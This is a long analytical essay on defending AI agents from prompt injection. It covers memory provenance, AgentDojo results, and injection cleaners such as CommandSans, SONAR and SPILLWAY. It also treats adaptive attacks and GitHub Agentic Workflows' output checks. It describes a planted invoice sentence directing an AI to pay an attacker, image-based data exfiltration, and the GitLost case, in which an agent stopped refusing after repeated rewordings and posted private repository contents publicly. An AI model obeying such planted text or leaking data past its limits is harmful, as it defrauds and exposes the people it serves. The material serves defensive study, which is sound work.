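Selective repair preserves more, but the shop first has to find the note. *MemAudit* (2026) describes a method for tracing a harmful action back to the stored memories that caused it. Deleting the note may not undo the damage. If the false refund period replaced the correct one, the shop also has to restore the correct one. Chalef therefore recommends keeping a replaced fact, marked as invalid, with a record of what replaced it. Zep's software does this, but an operator still has to restore the old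 fact by hand.

### Provenance through summaries

This repair work depends on knowing where each note came from, and summarising tends to erase that information. Schneider describes an agent that stores summaries of emails for several weeks without recording their sources. If the agent then misbehaves, it may be impossible to tell which email caused it. Chalef calls this loss of origin "authority laundering". The refund summary that drops the words "the customer claims" is an example.

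Suppose the shop's memory contains four notes. Three come from one customer's emails and mention a ninety-day refund period. The fourth comes from the order system and shows that she has bought from the shop for ten years. Consolidation might turn these into "Long-standing customers get ninety days for refunds", which sounds like policy. If the program labels the new note "written by the shop's model", a read-time filter will accept it, and deleting the customer's emails will not remove it.

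A safer program lists all four sources on the merged note and treats the note as no more trustworthy than the least trusted of them. The program should write this label from its own records, because an attacker could also get the model that writes the summary to write the wrong label. It should also store both the date the text claims and the date the note arrived. Many memory systems prefer the newer of two conflicting claims, and an attacker can put any date in an email but cannot change the arrival date, which comes from the shop's clock.

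The labels let the shop use a note for some tasks and not others. Its agent can read the ninety-day note when drafting a friendly reply, while the program that issues refunds ignores any note with an email among its sources and looks up the refund period on the policy page. Chalef would go further and let no value from memory authorise an action, whatever its label. That seems right for bank accounts and refund limits, because the shop already has those values in a system that customers' emails cannot change.

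With strict labels, merging notes can only add to the list of sources, so after enough rounds of consolidation nearly every note will list a customer email, and the refund program will ignore nearly all the notes. The shop can prevent this by merging only notes of the same trust level and storing each level separately, as GitHub does with its agents' memory.

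## Detectors and cleaners that judge what tool results say

Separating notes by trust level helps with text the shop has already stored, but it does little for a fresh tool result. An emailed invoice comes from outside, and the agent still has to read it to pay it. Many designers therefore put a screen between the tool and the model to check the text itself. Some screens block the whole result, and others delete only the part that looks hostile.

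### AgentDojo

Most designers test their screens on AgentDojo, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. It simulates a bank account, a team chat, a travel service, and an office with email, calendar and files. Across these settings there are 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill or summarising an article for a colleague. Each setting also has its own attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker. The benchmark plants an instruction to pursue one of these goals in text that the agent will read during its task.

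AgentDojo pairs every user task with every injected goal from the same setting. The office setting has 40 tasks and 14 goals, which makes 560 pairs. Banking adds 144, chat 105 and travel 140, for a total of 949. (The first version had 629.) After each run, a program inspects the simulated accounts and inboxes to see what the agent did. Utility without attacks is the share of the 97 user tasks that the agent completes when no text is planted. Utility under attack is the share of pairs in which it completes the user's task with the planted text present, and the attack success rate is the share in which it carries out the injected goal. A run in which the agent does both counts towards both measures.

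Results from different papers are hard to compare, partly because researchers average them differently. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) gives AgentDojo's four settings equal weight and reports that one of the benchmark's attacks succeeds 34.2% of the time against GPT-4o without a defence. Weighting all 949 pairs equally would give about 23%, because the office setting accounts for more than half of the pairs and only 11.6% of the attacks there work.

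They also found faults in the benchmark. In one banking task, the planted text replaced the contents of the bill, so even an agent that ignored the attack could not pay it. Another task failed the agent for sending a colleague two messages instead of one, even if one of them was exactly right. Fixing such faults raised the undefended agent's utility under attack from 60.9% to 72.2%, so the benchmark caused some of the failures that older papers attributed to attacks.

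### One invoice

Suppose a clerk asks the shop's agent to pay the latest packaging invoice, and the mail tool returns six sentences:

1. This is invoice 2291 for packaging.
2. The total for 400 boxes is £312.
3. Please pay by Friday.
4. Our account number is 40718825.
5. Thank you for your business.
6. A planted sentence, which tells any AI assistant reading the invoice to send £500 to a second account.

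An ideal screen would remove only the sixth sentence. The third sentence is also an instruction, but it is legitimate, and the shop needs it to pay on time.

### Blocking the whole result

The first design is a classifier that scores the whole tool result and blocks it if the score passes a threshold. If the classifier detects the planted sentence, the £500 is safe, but the agent doesn't receive the total or the account number either, so the supplier goes unpaid until a person steps in. If "please pay by Friday" triggers the classifier on a clean invoice, the shop gets the same delay even though there was no attack.

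Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested a detector from the security company Protect AI on their repaired version of AgentDojo. The detector cut GPT-4o's utility without attacks from 82.0% to 41.1% and still let 15.5% of attacks succeed. In *CommandSans*, Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2025) used a different detector, Sentinel. It stopped every attack on GPT-4o but cut the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 67 of 97 to 7.

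Part of the reason is that agents read many tool results. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 5% of harmless results and a task needs ten of them. If the errors are independent, false alarms will interrupt about 40% of tasks. This problem is separate from the low precision that any detector has when attacks are rare, and it affects even companies that nobody is attacking.

Detectors also tend to catch only attacks that resemble those in their training data. On BIPIA, a benchmark that hides instructions in emails, tables, news and code, Sentinel cut attack success on email questions from 68.5% to 6.5%, but did not reduce it on news summaries (61.5% without Sentinel, 63.0% with it).

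### Rewriting the result

The second design gives the tool result and the user's request to a language model, which returns a cleaned copy. Bhagwatkar and colleagues tell this model to remove anything that asks the agent to do something unrelated to the request, and to keep the original format. They compared it with other defences, again using GPT-4o on the repaired benchmark:

| Defence | Utility, no attack | Utility under attack | Attack success |
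|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 72.2% | 34.3% |
| Protect AI detector | 41.1% | 39.7% | 15.5% |
| Repeating the user's request after each tool result | 82.8% | 79.9% | 22.4% |
| Rewriting model | 67.1% | 72.6% | 0.0% |

The rewriter stopped almost every attack, but it lowered the agent's task completion rate by 15 percentage points when there was no attack. Bhagwatkar and colleagues examined nine tasks that got worse and attributed two to the rewriter and seven to mistakes by the agent. That explanation somewhat understates the rewriter's role. Random variation in the agent's mistakes should raise some scores as often as it lowers others, and a rewriter can make a text harder to use without deleting any facts. The size of the loss is uncertain, because repeated runs differed by several points. On the original benchmark, the paper reports a utility of 74% for the rewriter in its main table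 and 68% in its appendix.

The rewriter would probably keep the invoice's "please pay by Friday", which is part of the request. The planted sentence is harder to judge than an instruction to email the customer list somewhere, because both it and the clerk ask for a payment. The model has to work out that the second account has nothing to do with the invoice.

The rewriter also rewrites every character, including the account number, so a copying error could send £312 to a stranger. The shop can guard against this with a syntactic check that every number in the cleaned copy also appears in the original. A stricter check would accept the copy only if it could be made by deleting parts of the original.

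A language model that rewrites hostile text to clean it can be hijacked by that text, like any other model that reads it. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (Datta, Umble and colleagues, 2026) tested an older defence in which a model paraphrases the text first. In 82.7% of cases, the paraphrasing model carried out the planted task itself. The attack then seemed to have failed, because the main model never saw the instruction.

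### Removing only what addresses an AI

CommandSans, the third design, labels each token as part of an instruction to an AI system or not and deletes the ones that are, without writing any text itself. Das and colleagues chose this target because deciding whether an instruction is malicious depends on the context, whereas data should not normally contain instructions to an AI. One of their training examples, which resembles the shop's invoice, is a letter that asks its human reader to make a payment by the end of the week and also contains a note to an email assistant, and the training labels mark only the note.

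CommandSans would therefore keep "please pay by Friday" and delete the planted sentence. The account number would stay exactly as the supplier wrote it.

The labelling model is small, with 279 million parameters, and cannot follow instructions, which makes it harder to hijack than a rewriter. Das and colleagues had GPT-4 label instructions to AI in 4,000 ordinary texts and trained the model on the result. They also trained a second version, CommandSans\*, which saw an additional 5,431 invented tool results containing attacks. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, they got these results:

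| Defence | Utility, no attack | Utility under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.1% | 46.9% | 34.7% |
| Sentinel, blocking | 7.2% | 7.8% | 0.0% |
| Same small model, trained to delete malicious text | 79.4% | 54.0% | 21.9% |
| CommandSans | 74.2% | 63.0% | 5.8% |
| CommandSans\* | 77.3% | 63.8% | 3.5% |

The third row supports the choice of target, because a model of the same kind trained to find malicious text let through almost four times as many attacks as plain CommandSans. The utility figures without attacks are noisy because 97 tasks are too few to measure small differences. Utility rose from 69.1% to 77.3%, but cleaning harmless text is unlikely to make an agent better at its job.

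The drop from 34% to 3% in the paper's abstract comes from CommandSans\*, which was trained on examples of prompt injection, although the abstract also stresses that the method needs none. Without those examples, the figure is 5.8%, which is still very good. The extra training hurt results on BIPIA, where plain CommandSans cut attack success from 57.1% to 13.8% and CommandSans\* cut it only to 26.5%. The added examples may have taught it to recognize one kind of attack at the expense of others. The plain version looks like the better choice for the shop, whose attackers are probably unfamiliar with AgentDojo.

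Neither version helped much when the hostile text was code. Das and colleagues found that the cleaner removed the instruction but left the harmful code it referred to, and the model used the code anyway. Similarly, CommandSans would leave a false account number in the invoice's fourth sentence because the number isn't an instruction.

### Pruning the sentences that do not fit

Datta and colleagues' SONAR, the fourth design, compares each sentence with the user's request and removes those that clash with it. It uses a natural language inference model, which estimates the probability that one sentence implies another (entailment, $p_e$) or contradicts it ($p_c$). For the request $I$ and each sentence $S_i$, it calculates two scores:

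$$a_i = p_e(I, S_i) - p_c(I, S_i), \qquad c_i = p_c(S_i, I).$$

The first score is low when the request contradicts the sentence, and the second is high when the sentence contradicts the request. SONAR then compares each sentence with the rest of the same document. It converts the scores to z-scores, the number of standard deviations above the document's average, and adds them:

$$q_i = z(c_i) + z(-a_i).$$

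A sentence becomes a "seed" for removal if its $q_i$ is at least 1.5 standard deviations above the average $q$.

Suppose the first five sentences of the invoice all have $a = 0$ and $c = 0.02$, while the planted one has $a = -0.6$ and $c = 0.2$. The planted sentence's contradiction score is low in absolute terms, but it is 2.24 standard deviations above the document's average, as is its $-a$. Its total is 4.47, against −0.89 for each of the others. The standard deviation of the totals is 2, so the threshold is 3, and only the planted sentence exceeds it.

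However, SONAR also uses the inference model to estimate the probability that each sentence is an instruction or command. A probability of 0.5 or more makes the sentence a seed regardless of its other scores, and "Please pay by Friday" would very probably qualify. SONAR then deletes everything from the first seed to the last, because attacks often run over several sentences and Datta and colleagues would rather delete a harmless sentence than leave part of an attack. On the invoice, this removes sentences 3 to 6, including the account number, so the agent would know that it owes £312 but not whom to pay or when.

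The program also removes neighbouring sentences that fit the request badly or have strong entailment links to a seed, up to two links away. In tests, one type of attack succeeded 25.5% of the time when the program removed only the seeds, and 1.4% of the time with the full method.

On AlpacaFarm, a set of 208 short prompts with outside text, attacks on Meta's Llama 3 8B succeeded at most 1.9% of the time with SONAR running. On BIPIA, they succeeded 4.75% of the time on average. SONAR was weakest on code, where 15.0% of attacks worked, compared with 36.5% under the next best defence. Datta and colleagues did not test it on AgentDojo or with agents that call tools, so it is unknown how many fraudulent payments it would prevent or how many legitimate ones it would disrupt.

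SONAR also removes sentences from clean text by design. If no sentence qualifies as a seed, it removes the most suspicious one, unless that would leave nothing. Across five models, this lowered the score for completing clean tasks by about 4 points. The real loss may be larger, because the score deliberately excludes factual correctness. For example, if SONAR removed the account number from an invoice, the resulting answer could still count as an attempt at the right task.

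Datta and colleagues report that changing the thresholds did not affect their results, and they conclude that hostile and harmless sentences get very different scores. Short texts may be part of the explanation. AlpacaFarm's outside texts averaged 2.2 sentences when clean and 3.2 with the simplest attack. In a three-sentence text, no sentence's score can be more than 1.42 standard deviations above the average, so none can reach the threshold of 1.5. The fallback then picks the top sentence whatever the exact setting.

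### Cleaning by fixed rules

*SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) describes a program that cleans tool results without calling a model. It deletes forged conversation turns, text that addresses the agent about its task or dictates a tool call, and claims that a payee's account has changed. It also deletes anything inside the wrapper that AgentDojo's standard attack puts around its planted instructions, and it keeps what it removes as evidence.

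A second part checks where each action would send something. It normally allows a payment or message only if the user named the recipient or a read-only tool returned the recipient in a typed field, such as an email's sender. In the second case, the same address or account must not also appear in free text. Fixed rules allow some exceptions. A language model running on the company's own machine can reconsider some refusals, but the program never sends it cases where the recipient appears in the deleted evidence.

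On the invoice, "please pay by Friday" would probably match no rule and stay. The planted sentence addresses an AI assistant, so a rule would probably delete it and everything after it in the tool result. If the attacker had put it above the account number, the rule would delete the account number too. The supplier's account appears only in the body of the email, so the second part would at first refuse the £312 payment, and an exception or the local model would have to allow it. If the agent also tried to send the £500, the program would refuse without calling the model. Bypassing the model matters here because, in a test without the cleaner, the local model approved a transfer to the attacker's account when the user had asked the agent to pay a bill.

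Lim and colleagues tested three smaller models on all four AgentDojo settings, and no standard attack succeeded in any of the twelve combinations. When there was no attack, the agents completed an average of 52.2% of tasks with the defence and 54.0% without it. Under attack, they completed 47.4% with the defence and 41.7% without it. The improvement under attack makes sense, because an agent isn't distracted by a planted instruction it never reads. The system added less than one model call per task, whereas three defences that use a model to supervise the agent added between 2.2 and 13.6.

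The attack success rates of zero come mainly from the check on recipients. Lim and colleagues tested the parts separately on only one model. On that model, the recipient check alone stopped every attack, and adding the cleaner raised utility under attack by about 10 points in the chat and travel settings.

The cleaner's score on the standard attack can't show how well it generalises, because one of its rules refers specifically to that attack's wrapper. A real attacker has no reason to use the wrapper, so that rule would do nothing in the shop. Better evidence comes from attacks that other researchers had generated automatically against other targets. With the first version of SPILLWAY, between 0.7% and 1.4% of the attacks in one such set succeeded. Lim and colleagues then added the rules about addresses and changed accounts, and the success rate fell to zero, but four of those attacks had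 served as examples for the new rules. On two sets they had held back, the success rates were 1.4% and 0%.

Another set of attacks came from PISmith, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. These attacks succeeded 0.6% of the time, but the protected agent completed only 26.3% of its tasks. With DRIFT, one of the three supervising defences, the agent completed 42.8% of its tasks and 6.4% of the attacks succeeded. This is consistent with a cleaner that misses unfamiliar wording and a recipient check that still works.

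The check on recipients should transfer better, because rewording an email doesn't move an account number into a typed field. But someone has to list the tools that send things and the inputs that specify a recipient. Lim and colleagues used 19 input names for AgentDojo and had to add 6 for another benchmark. The check also doesn't catch false information in a message to the right person.

### Attackers who know the defence

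Nearly all of these figures come from attacks whose writers had not seen the defence. For *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences after studying them. The defences were meant to stop prompt injection and jailbreaks (requests worded to get past a model's refusals). In the original evaluations, attack success rates were near zero for most of them. The adaptive attacks evaded all twelve, with success rates above 90% for most.

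Bhagwatkar and colleagues found something similar on a smaller scale, in AgentDojo's chat setting. They attacked in three stages, trying each stage only where the previous one had failed. The first used one of the benchmark's own attacks, the second used seven fixed templates written to look less like attacks, and the third used an automated attacker that had information about the defence and could revise each attempt up to ten times. Against their own rewriter, the first stage never worked, the templates succeeded in 12.5% of cases, and the automated attacker succeeded in another 17.5%, for a total of 30%. In the same test, the attack success rate against PromptArmor, a competing defence that uses a model to find and remove injections, rose from 8% to 75.5%, almost entirely because of the templates.

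In 2026, Datta and colleagues retested DataSentinel, a detector that is itself a language model, using attacks optimised against it, and the detector failed every time. They also retested SecAlign, which trains a model to ignore instructions in data. Earlier tests had counted an attack as successful only if the attacker's answer came at the start of the response. When they counted the answer anywhere in the response, simple attacks succeeded 38.0% of the time.

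Lim and colleagues ran the PISmith attacks against several defences, with GPT-4o mini as the agent. Without a defence, 56.8% of the attacks succeeded. The rate was 48.9% with special marks around the untrusted text, 2.5% with the Protect AI detector, and between 6.1% and 9.6% with the three supervising defences. These results are encouraging, but every defence, including SPILLWAY with its rate of 0.6%, faced the same prepared texts, which were not adapted to get past any particular defence.

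When SONAR's designers attacked it themselves, at most 2.4% of attempts succeeded. They acknowledge that a determined attacker who knew the system might do better. The result deserves some caution, since most of the twelve defences also looked strong in their designers' own tests.

Defenders reply that even a filter that misses some attacks reduces the number that succeed and makes each one harder to carry out. Das and colleagues have some evidence for this from people who tried to break plain CommandSans. The attackers had its source code and could see which words it deleted, but they did not have the trained model. They succeeded in 2.8% of attempts, compared with 34.4% when the defence was switched off, and found only two kinds of attack that worked. Bhagwatkar and colleagues similarly argue that beating their rewriter takes a much stronger attacker and more effort, although their fixed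 templates beat it one time in eight.

The reply holds for attackers who guess. If tries are independent and each one against GPT-4o succeeds 34.7% of the time, an attacker needs two for a better than even chance of success. With CommandSans\*, the rate falls to 3.5% and he needs twenty. Twenty strange invoices from one sender are much easier to notice than two, especially if the shop counts the sentences its cleaner removes for each sender. But an attacker who can test against a copy of the filter can privately try wordings until one works, then send it to every shop that uses the same product.

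The shop can therefore use a filter to reduce routine attacks, but a benchmark score of 3.5% doesn't justify dropping the recipient check or a clerk's approval for large payments.

### What a deployed screen costs

Published benchmarks show little about what a semantic screen costs in use with real customers. Anthropic has released some figures for its Constitutional Classifiers, which look for attempts to get dangerous information from its models, such as help with chemical weapons. These classifiers serve a different purpose from the screens above, so the figures are useful here only as evidence about cost and false alarms.

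The system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) checked both the user's request and the model's answer as it was generated. It increased compute use by 23.7% and refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Its successor, in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), has a first stage that uses little compute and checks everything, and a second that uses more but checks only what the first flags. OpenAI uses a similar arrangement for moderation. Anthropic reports that the successor refuses 0.05% of real traffic and uses 40 times less compute than a single classifier that reads every exchange in full.

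With a false-alarm rate of 0.05% per tool result, there would be a false alarm in about 0.5% of tasks that read ten results, compared with 40% for the detector that wrongly flags one result in twenty. On the parent company's million texts, the screen would flag about 500 harmless ones instead of nearly 10,000, few enough for a clerk to read in a day or so.

The shop should not expect a detector it buys to perform like this from the start, because Anthropic can measure refusals on an enormous amount of its own traffic and use them to adjust its thresholds. The shop can do the same on a small scale by running the detector in log-only mode on its own invoices and counting how often "please pay by Friday" triggers it. SONAR's inference model took about 0.04 seconds on clean text and up to 0.33 seconds on attacks, while the main model usually took several seconds to answer, so a small first stage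 would hardly delay a payment.

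## GitHub Agentic Workflows: checking what an agent publishes

SPILLWAY's recipient check looks at where an action would send something, not at the wording of an email. GitHub, the site where developers store and discuss code, puts similar checks on everything its agents publish. GitHub Agentic Workflows, launched in 2026, starts an agent when something happens in a repository (a project's store of code and discussion). The agent runs on Anthropic's Claude or GitHub's Copilot and can answer or label a bug report or propose a change to the code.

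GitHub calls such reports issues. Anyone with an account can normally open an issue in a public repository, and anyone on the internet can read the reply. If an agent answers the issues, a stranger can therefore write part of its input and see its output. Suppose the shop has a public repository for a plugin that other shops use and a private one for its payment code. An agent answers issues about the plugin.

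### An agent that can only propose

GitHub designed the system assuming that an agent will try to read and write things it should not, according to its *Under the hood*. The agent runs in a container, an isolated environment on the machine that runs the job. The agent can read from GitHub but not write to it, and a firewall limits which websites it can reach. A separate proxy holds the key for calling the language model, so the agent never sees the key.

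Without this isolation, every program in a GitHub job can read the passwords and keys stored on the machine. Claude Code Action runs Anthropic's coding agent in such jobs, and Microsoft (2026) warns that an attacker who can influence the agent might steer it toward sensitive files on the machine.

To publish a comment, the agent calls a tool that checks the text and adds a line to a file. Nothing appears on GitHub yet. After the agent exits, a separate job with write access reads the file, checks each proposed action and carries out those that pass. Each job should have only the permissions its own actions need, so one that posts comments cannot change code.

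The repository's owner decides which actions the agent may propose and how many of each. If the owner specifies nothing, the agent may open one issue per run. The owner can also turn on a preview mode, in which the job describes what it would have published without publishing it. Wikipedia's log-only filters serve the same purpose.

### Seven stages in a fixed order

GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification*, a working draft from May 2026, defines the rules for the second job. The job runs seven stages in order, and an action that fails any of the first six never reaches the last.

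1. The job compares the action with the schema for its type. A comment consists of a text and, optionally, the number of the issue it belongs to. Any other field causes a rejection.
2. It counts the actions of each type. The default maximum for comments, issues and pull requests (proposed code changes) is one per run.
3. It cleans the text. It removes links that use anything other than ordinary web or email addresses, and disables commands at the start of a comment, which could trigger other automation. It also puts a space into mentions of users who are not on an allowed list, so that GitHub does not notify them.
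4. If the owner has set an allowlist of web domains, the job replaces any address outside it with a notice and logs the original.
5. If the action targets another repository, the job checks that the owner has permitted that repository.
6. It replaces placeholders with real numbers. An agent may propose an issue and refer to it elsewhere before the issue exists.
7. It publishes the result.

If the agent proposes more actions of one type than the owner allows, the second stage cancels every action of that type. For example, if the owner allows three issues and the agent proposes four, the job publishes none. GitHub does this to avoid leaving a connected set half finished. As a result, a stranger can block three legitimate issues by getting the agent to propose a fourth.

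The maximum also applies to each run separately. If the shop's agent starts whenever somebody opens an issue, a stranger who opens 200 issues can get 200 comments. The shop would need a throttle on the person opening the issues, like Wikipedia's throttles on editors.

Comments are also limited to 65,536 characters, 10 mentions and 50 links, and the titles of issues and pull requests to 256 characters. The character limit for comments includes a footer that normally identifies the workflow and links to the run that produced it. These limits control spam more than leaks, because the longest comment holds about 16,000 tokens at four characters per token, enough for a long source file.

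The tool's description tells the agent these limits. A refused call returns the limit, the actual number and advice on fixing the text, so the agent can correct the comment during the same run. Errors about form like these reveal little, even to a hijacked agent. The second job repeats the size checks, because the tool's server runs alongside the agent and a hijacked agent might alter the file directly.

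The draft contradicts itself about whether the fifth stage rejects or allows actions on another repository when the owner has set no list. Owners should therefore set the list explicitly.

### What the cleaning leaves alone

The job does not clean code blocks, which are passages formatted as program code. One part of GitHub's draft exempts them only from the rules on commands and mentions, but a later part exempts them from all cleaning. The exemption makes sense because GitHub displays code literally, so a command inside it does nothing, and changing a character could break a program that somebody copies.

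This reasoning applies to people and browsers but not to other models. If a second agent reads the comment, it receives an instruction inside a code block like any other text. An owner who expects agents to read each other's comments needs another check before the second agent starts.

Link filtering is off unless the owner sets an allowlist. An image's address can carry data to whoever runs the server, and a page normally loads its images when someone opens it. The allowlist therefore matters more for images than for links, which a person has to click.

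GitHub has had this problem in another product. OECD's *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025) records a flaw called CamoLeak in GitHub's assistant for questions about code. According to VPNCentral's *Hackers exploited GitHub Copilot flaw to exfiltrate sensitive data from private repositories*, the data left through GitHub's own image delivery service, so blocking suspicious domains did little to help. GitHub responded by disabling images in the chat, which is a crude fix but doesn't depend on recognising a hostile address.

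A single broad entry can also weaken an allowlist. GitHub's sample list includes every site under github.io, where any GitHub user can publish pages, so a stranger could host an image at a permitted address. The shop should list only sites whose content it controls.

The draft's Unicode rules delete control characters and four zero-width characters, including the joiners that Persian words and family emoji need, but they leave tag characters in place. The draft also requires that cleaning a text twice give the same result as cleaning it once, but a single pass in the listed order, normalising and then deleting, does not guarantee this. GitHub's actual program may handle all of this better.

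### A model that reads the proposals

Before the write job starts, a language model reads what the agent proposes to publish. According to GitHub's *Threat Detection*, the model answers three yes-or-no questions and gives its reasons: whether the output shows signs of prompt injection, whether it leaks secrets such as passwords or access keys, and whether a proposed code change is malicious. If any answer is yes, the run fails and nothing is published.

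This semantic check has an advantage over the screens on tool results because it can compare what the agent is about to do with the workflow's purpose. For example, a comment announcing a refund would look odd coming from an agent whose job is to label bugs.

By default, the detector uses the same model as the agent. The owner doesn't have to set up another one, but the two probably share blind spots. If the agent repeats part of the hostile text in its comment, the detector also reads that text. The owner can choose a different model with one setting, add instructions, such as to look for a particular weakness, or run other programs after the model. GitHub's description of this check includes no detection or false-alarm rates, so the owner would have to measure them.

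In one of GitHub's sample programs, a semantic check fails because of a mistake in the code around it. The program sends the proposals to Llama Guard 3, Meta's moderation model, and searches the reply for the word "safe". Llama Guard answers "safe" or "unsafe", and because "unsafe" contains "safe", the sample as published in April 2026 accepts texts that the model has flagged. It stops the run only if the reply contains neither word. A single test with a hostile text would have revealed the mistake, which is the same kind of matching error that AOL's filter made with Scunthorpe.

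The detection job is designed to fail closed, so a fault in the check, such as a dropped network connection or a model error, keeps the write job from running. An outage at the model's provider therefore stops all of the shop's automated replies. If the detector failed open, the replies would continue, but an attacker could get past it by making it crash.

In May 2026 GitHub added rules for a warn mode, in which a detected threat does not always stop the action. The result depends on the type of action:

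| Types of action | Examples | What happens after a warning |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | Comments, issues, new pull requests | The action goes ahead with a prominent caution and a threat label |
| 1 | Adding code to an existing pull request | The job opens a new pull request instead, with the same caution |
| 22 | Merging code, closing issues, starting other workflows | The job refuses and reports a failure |

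This division works well for bad code, because a pull request with a caution on it changes nothing until somebody merges it. But a comment that leaks a password is just as public with a caution above it, and strangers may see it before a reviewer does. An owner whose agent can read private material and post in public should keep the blocking behaviour.

Warn mode also lets an agent store a flagged note in a memory that GitHub keeps as a managed comment. The next run reads only the text between two markers in that comment. If the warning is outside the markers, the next agent reads the note without seeing the warning.

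### Choosing whose text the agent reads

The checks so far apply to the agent's output. *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from GitHub's research group GitHub Next, describes a matching check on the agent's input. This check is based on a text's author and the review it has received, not on its content.

| Level | What qualifies |
|---|---|
| Merged | Merged pull requests and code on the main branch |
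| Approved | Text from owners, members and collaborators, and everything in private repositories |
| Unapproved | Text from contributors, including first-time ones |
| None | Text from anonymous users and newcomers with no history |
| Blocked | Text from users whom the owner has blocked |

The owner sets a minimum level, and a program removes any content below that level before the agent sees it. GitHub Next suggests "merged" for agents that review code and "approved" for those that maintain documentation. It suggests "unapproved" for agents that sort incoming issues, because they have to read strangers' text. That level still excludes newcomers, who may be the customers reporting most of the shop's bugs.

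Maintainers can raise an item's level by adding a chosen label or a thumbs-up. A thumbs-down lowers the level and overrides a thumbs-up. These actions take very little effort and record human review as part of the item's provenance. GitHub Next does not explain what happens if the author edits an issue after a maintainer has endorsed it. Unless the edit cancels the endorsement, the agent could read text that nobody approved. Pinning solves this problem for tool descriptions.

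The filter's main strength is that attackers can't raise their level by rewording an issue. Its labels can still be wrong for other reasons. Everything in a private repository counts as approved, so if the shop's software files each customer email there as an issue, strangers' text gets the same level as a colleague's. GitHub's built-in list of trusted bots includes Copilot, whose text also counts as approved. If Copilot summarises a stranger's issue in a comment, the comment appears to get a higher level than the issue had, which is another case of trust inheritance.

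### Memory separated by trust

GitHub applies the same idea to the files that agents keep between runs. A workflow's minimum level decides where its notes go. Suppose one of the shop's agents reads strangers' issues, and another prepares releases and reads only merged code. If a stranger tricks the first agent into noting that releases no longer need tests, the second agent never receives that note, because notes do not pass from a lower level to a higher one.

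GitHub stores the levels as separate branches of a repository in Git, the version-tracking software it is built on. Before a run, a program combines the run's own branch with all the branches above it. If versions conflict, the program keeps the one from the higher level. The agent sees ordinary files and doesn't have to handle the branches. GitHub also puts the level and a hash of the filter settings into the name of each stored copy, so the agent should start with a fresh memory if the owner changes whom the filter treats as trusted.

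Two rules weaken this protection. The program assigns files that predate the scheme to "merged", the highest level, although nobody recorded where they came from. The search for a stored copy also ends with a general prefix that matches copies from every level, and when a copy is found that way, only the branches separate trusted notes from untrusted ones. GitHub keeps this prefix so that old files can be found, and plans to remove it in a later version. Another passage of the draft states that old copies will never match, so it isn't clear how often either rule applies.

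The specification calls a low-trust note reaching a high-trust run a violation of the Bell-LaPadula model, but that 1970s model protects secrecy. The rule against low-trust sources writing to high-trust ones comes from a related model by Kenneth Biba, which protects integrity. GitHub's scheme also protects integrity but not secrecy. It keeps bad notes away from trusted runs but does not keep private notes away from agents that answer strangers.

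### Two comments

Suppose a stranger's issue persuades the shop's plugin agent to post a comment with fifteen mentions and an image from a site the shop has not listed. The tool refuses the call because fifteen exceeds the limit of ten, and reports both numbers. The agent removes five names and tries again, and the tool accepts the comment and writes it to the file.

The detector reads the comment next and might flag the image. If it doesn't, the write job begins. The comment fits the schema, and it is the only one because the refused version was never recorded. The cleaning stage disables any of the ten mentions whose names aren't on the allowed list. If the shop has set a domain allowlist, the next stage replaces the image's address with a notice. The remaining stages change nothing, and an odd but harmless comment appears. Without a domain allowlist, the image appears too.

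If the agent can also read the private payment repository, the stranger could use the issue to ask what one of that repository's files contains. Suppose the agent replies with a 900-character quotation from the file. Every stage passes the comment unchanged because it has no mentions, links or commands, is the run's only comment, and goes to the issue that started the run.

Only the detector could flag the quotation, and it has little evidence to use. The quotation contains no password, and the agent is meant to answer questions. According to GitHub, custom detection programs can read the workflow's prompt, the proposed outputs and the code changes, none of which records the repository a sentence came from.

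The shop could add a program that checks each proposed comment for three-word sequences that also appear in the private files the agent has opened. Like duplicate filters, which use the same method, it would miss a paraphrase or a translation.

### GitLost

In July 2026, Noma Security published an attack that worked like the second comment. Levi's *GitLost* describes a workflow that started when somebody assigned an issue. The agent read the issue's title and body, could reply with a comment, and could read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

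Sasi Levi's team opened an issue that looked like a request from a sales executive after a customer meeting. An automatic rule assigned it, which started the agent. The agent fetched the README file (a project's introductory page) from a public repository and from a private one, and posted both in a public comment. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reports that the request also covered a third repository, which had no README. The published run used repositories under Noma's own account, so it shows that the leak was possible, not that a real attacker took anyone's data.

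Levi does not report what each check did, but the comment appeared, so it must have passed every check that was switched on. The design explains why most of them had no reason to stop it:

| Check | Why it did not apply |
|---|---|
| Separate write job | The owner had allowed the agent to post comments |
| Size and count limits | One comment of moderate length is normal output |
| Link allowlist | The data was in the comment's text and did not need a web address |
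| Cross-repository check | It covers where an agent writes, and this comment went to the repository where the issue was |
| Firewall | The data left through GitHub itself |

The remaining protections depended on judgement. Levi writes that GitHub had guardrails against this behaviour, but that the model stopped refusing after several variations of the request. The protection that failed seems to have been the model's own training, though he does not distinguish this from the detection job. Either way, the detector looks for credentials, which a README rarely contains.

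Levi also writes that an attacker needed only to open an issue in an organisation that uses Agentic Workflows. That is too broad, because the attack also required an agent that could read a private repository and comment in a public one. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports that Noma proposed a warning in GitHub's documentation about sharing keys between repositories, which suggests that someone has to grant the wider access. GitHub could reasonably call this a dangerous configuration rather than a flaw. Noma would answer that the product encourages owners to give an agent broad access and then has it read strangers' text.

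According to SiliconANGLE, Noma reported the problem to GitHub and published with GitHub's knowledge. The Next Web reports that by 8 July, GitHub had not added the proposed warning or replied to questions from The Register, a technology news site. Later that month, *GitLost* (Callahan, 2026) reported that GitHub had updated its documentation to describe the vulnerable configuration but had issued no security advisory. Both reports could be correct if GitHub made the change in between, but Callahan's article, published on a small news site, is weak evidence that it did.

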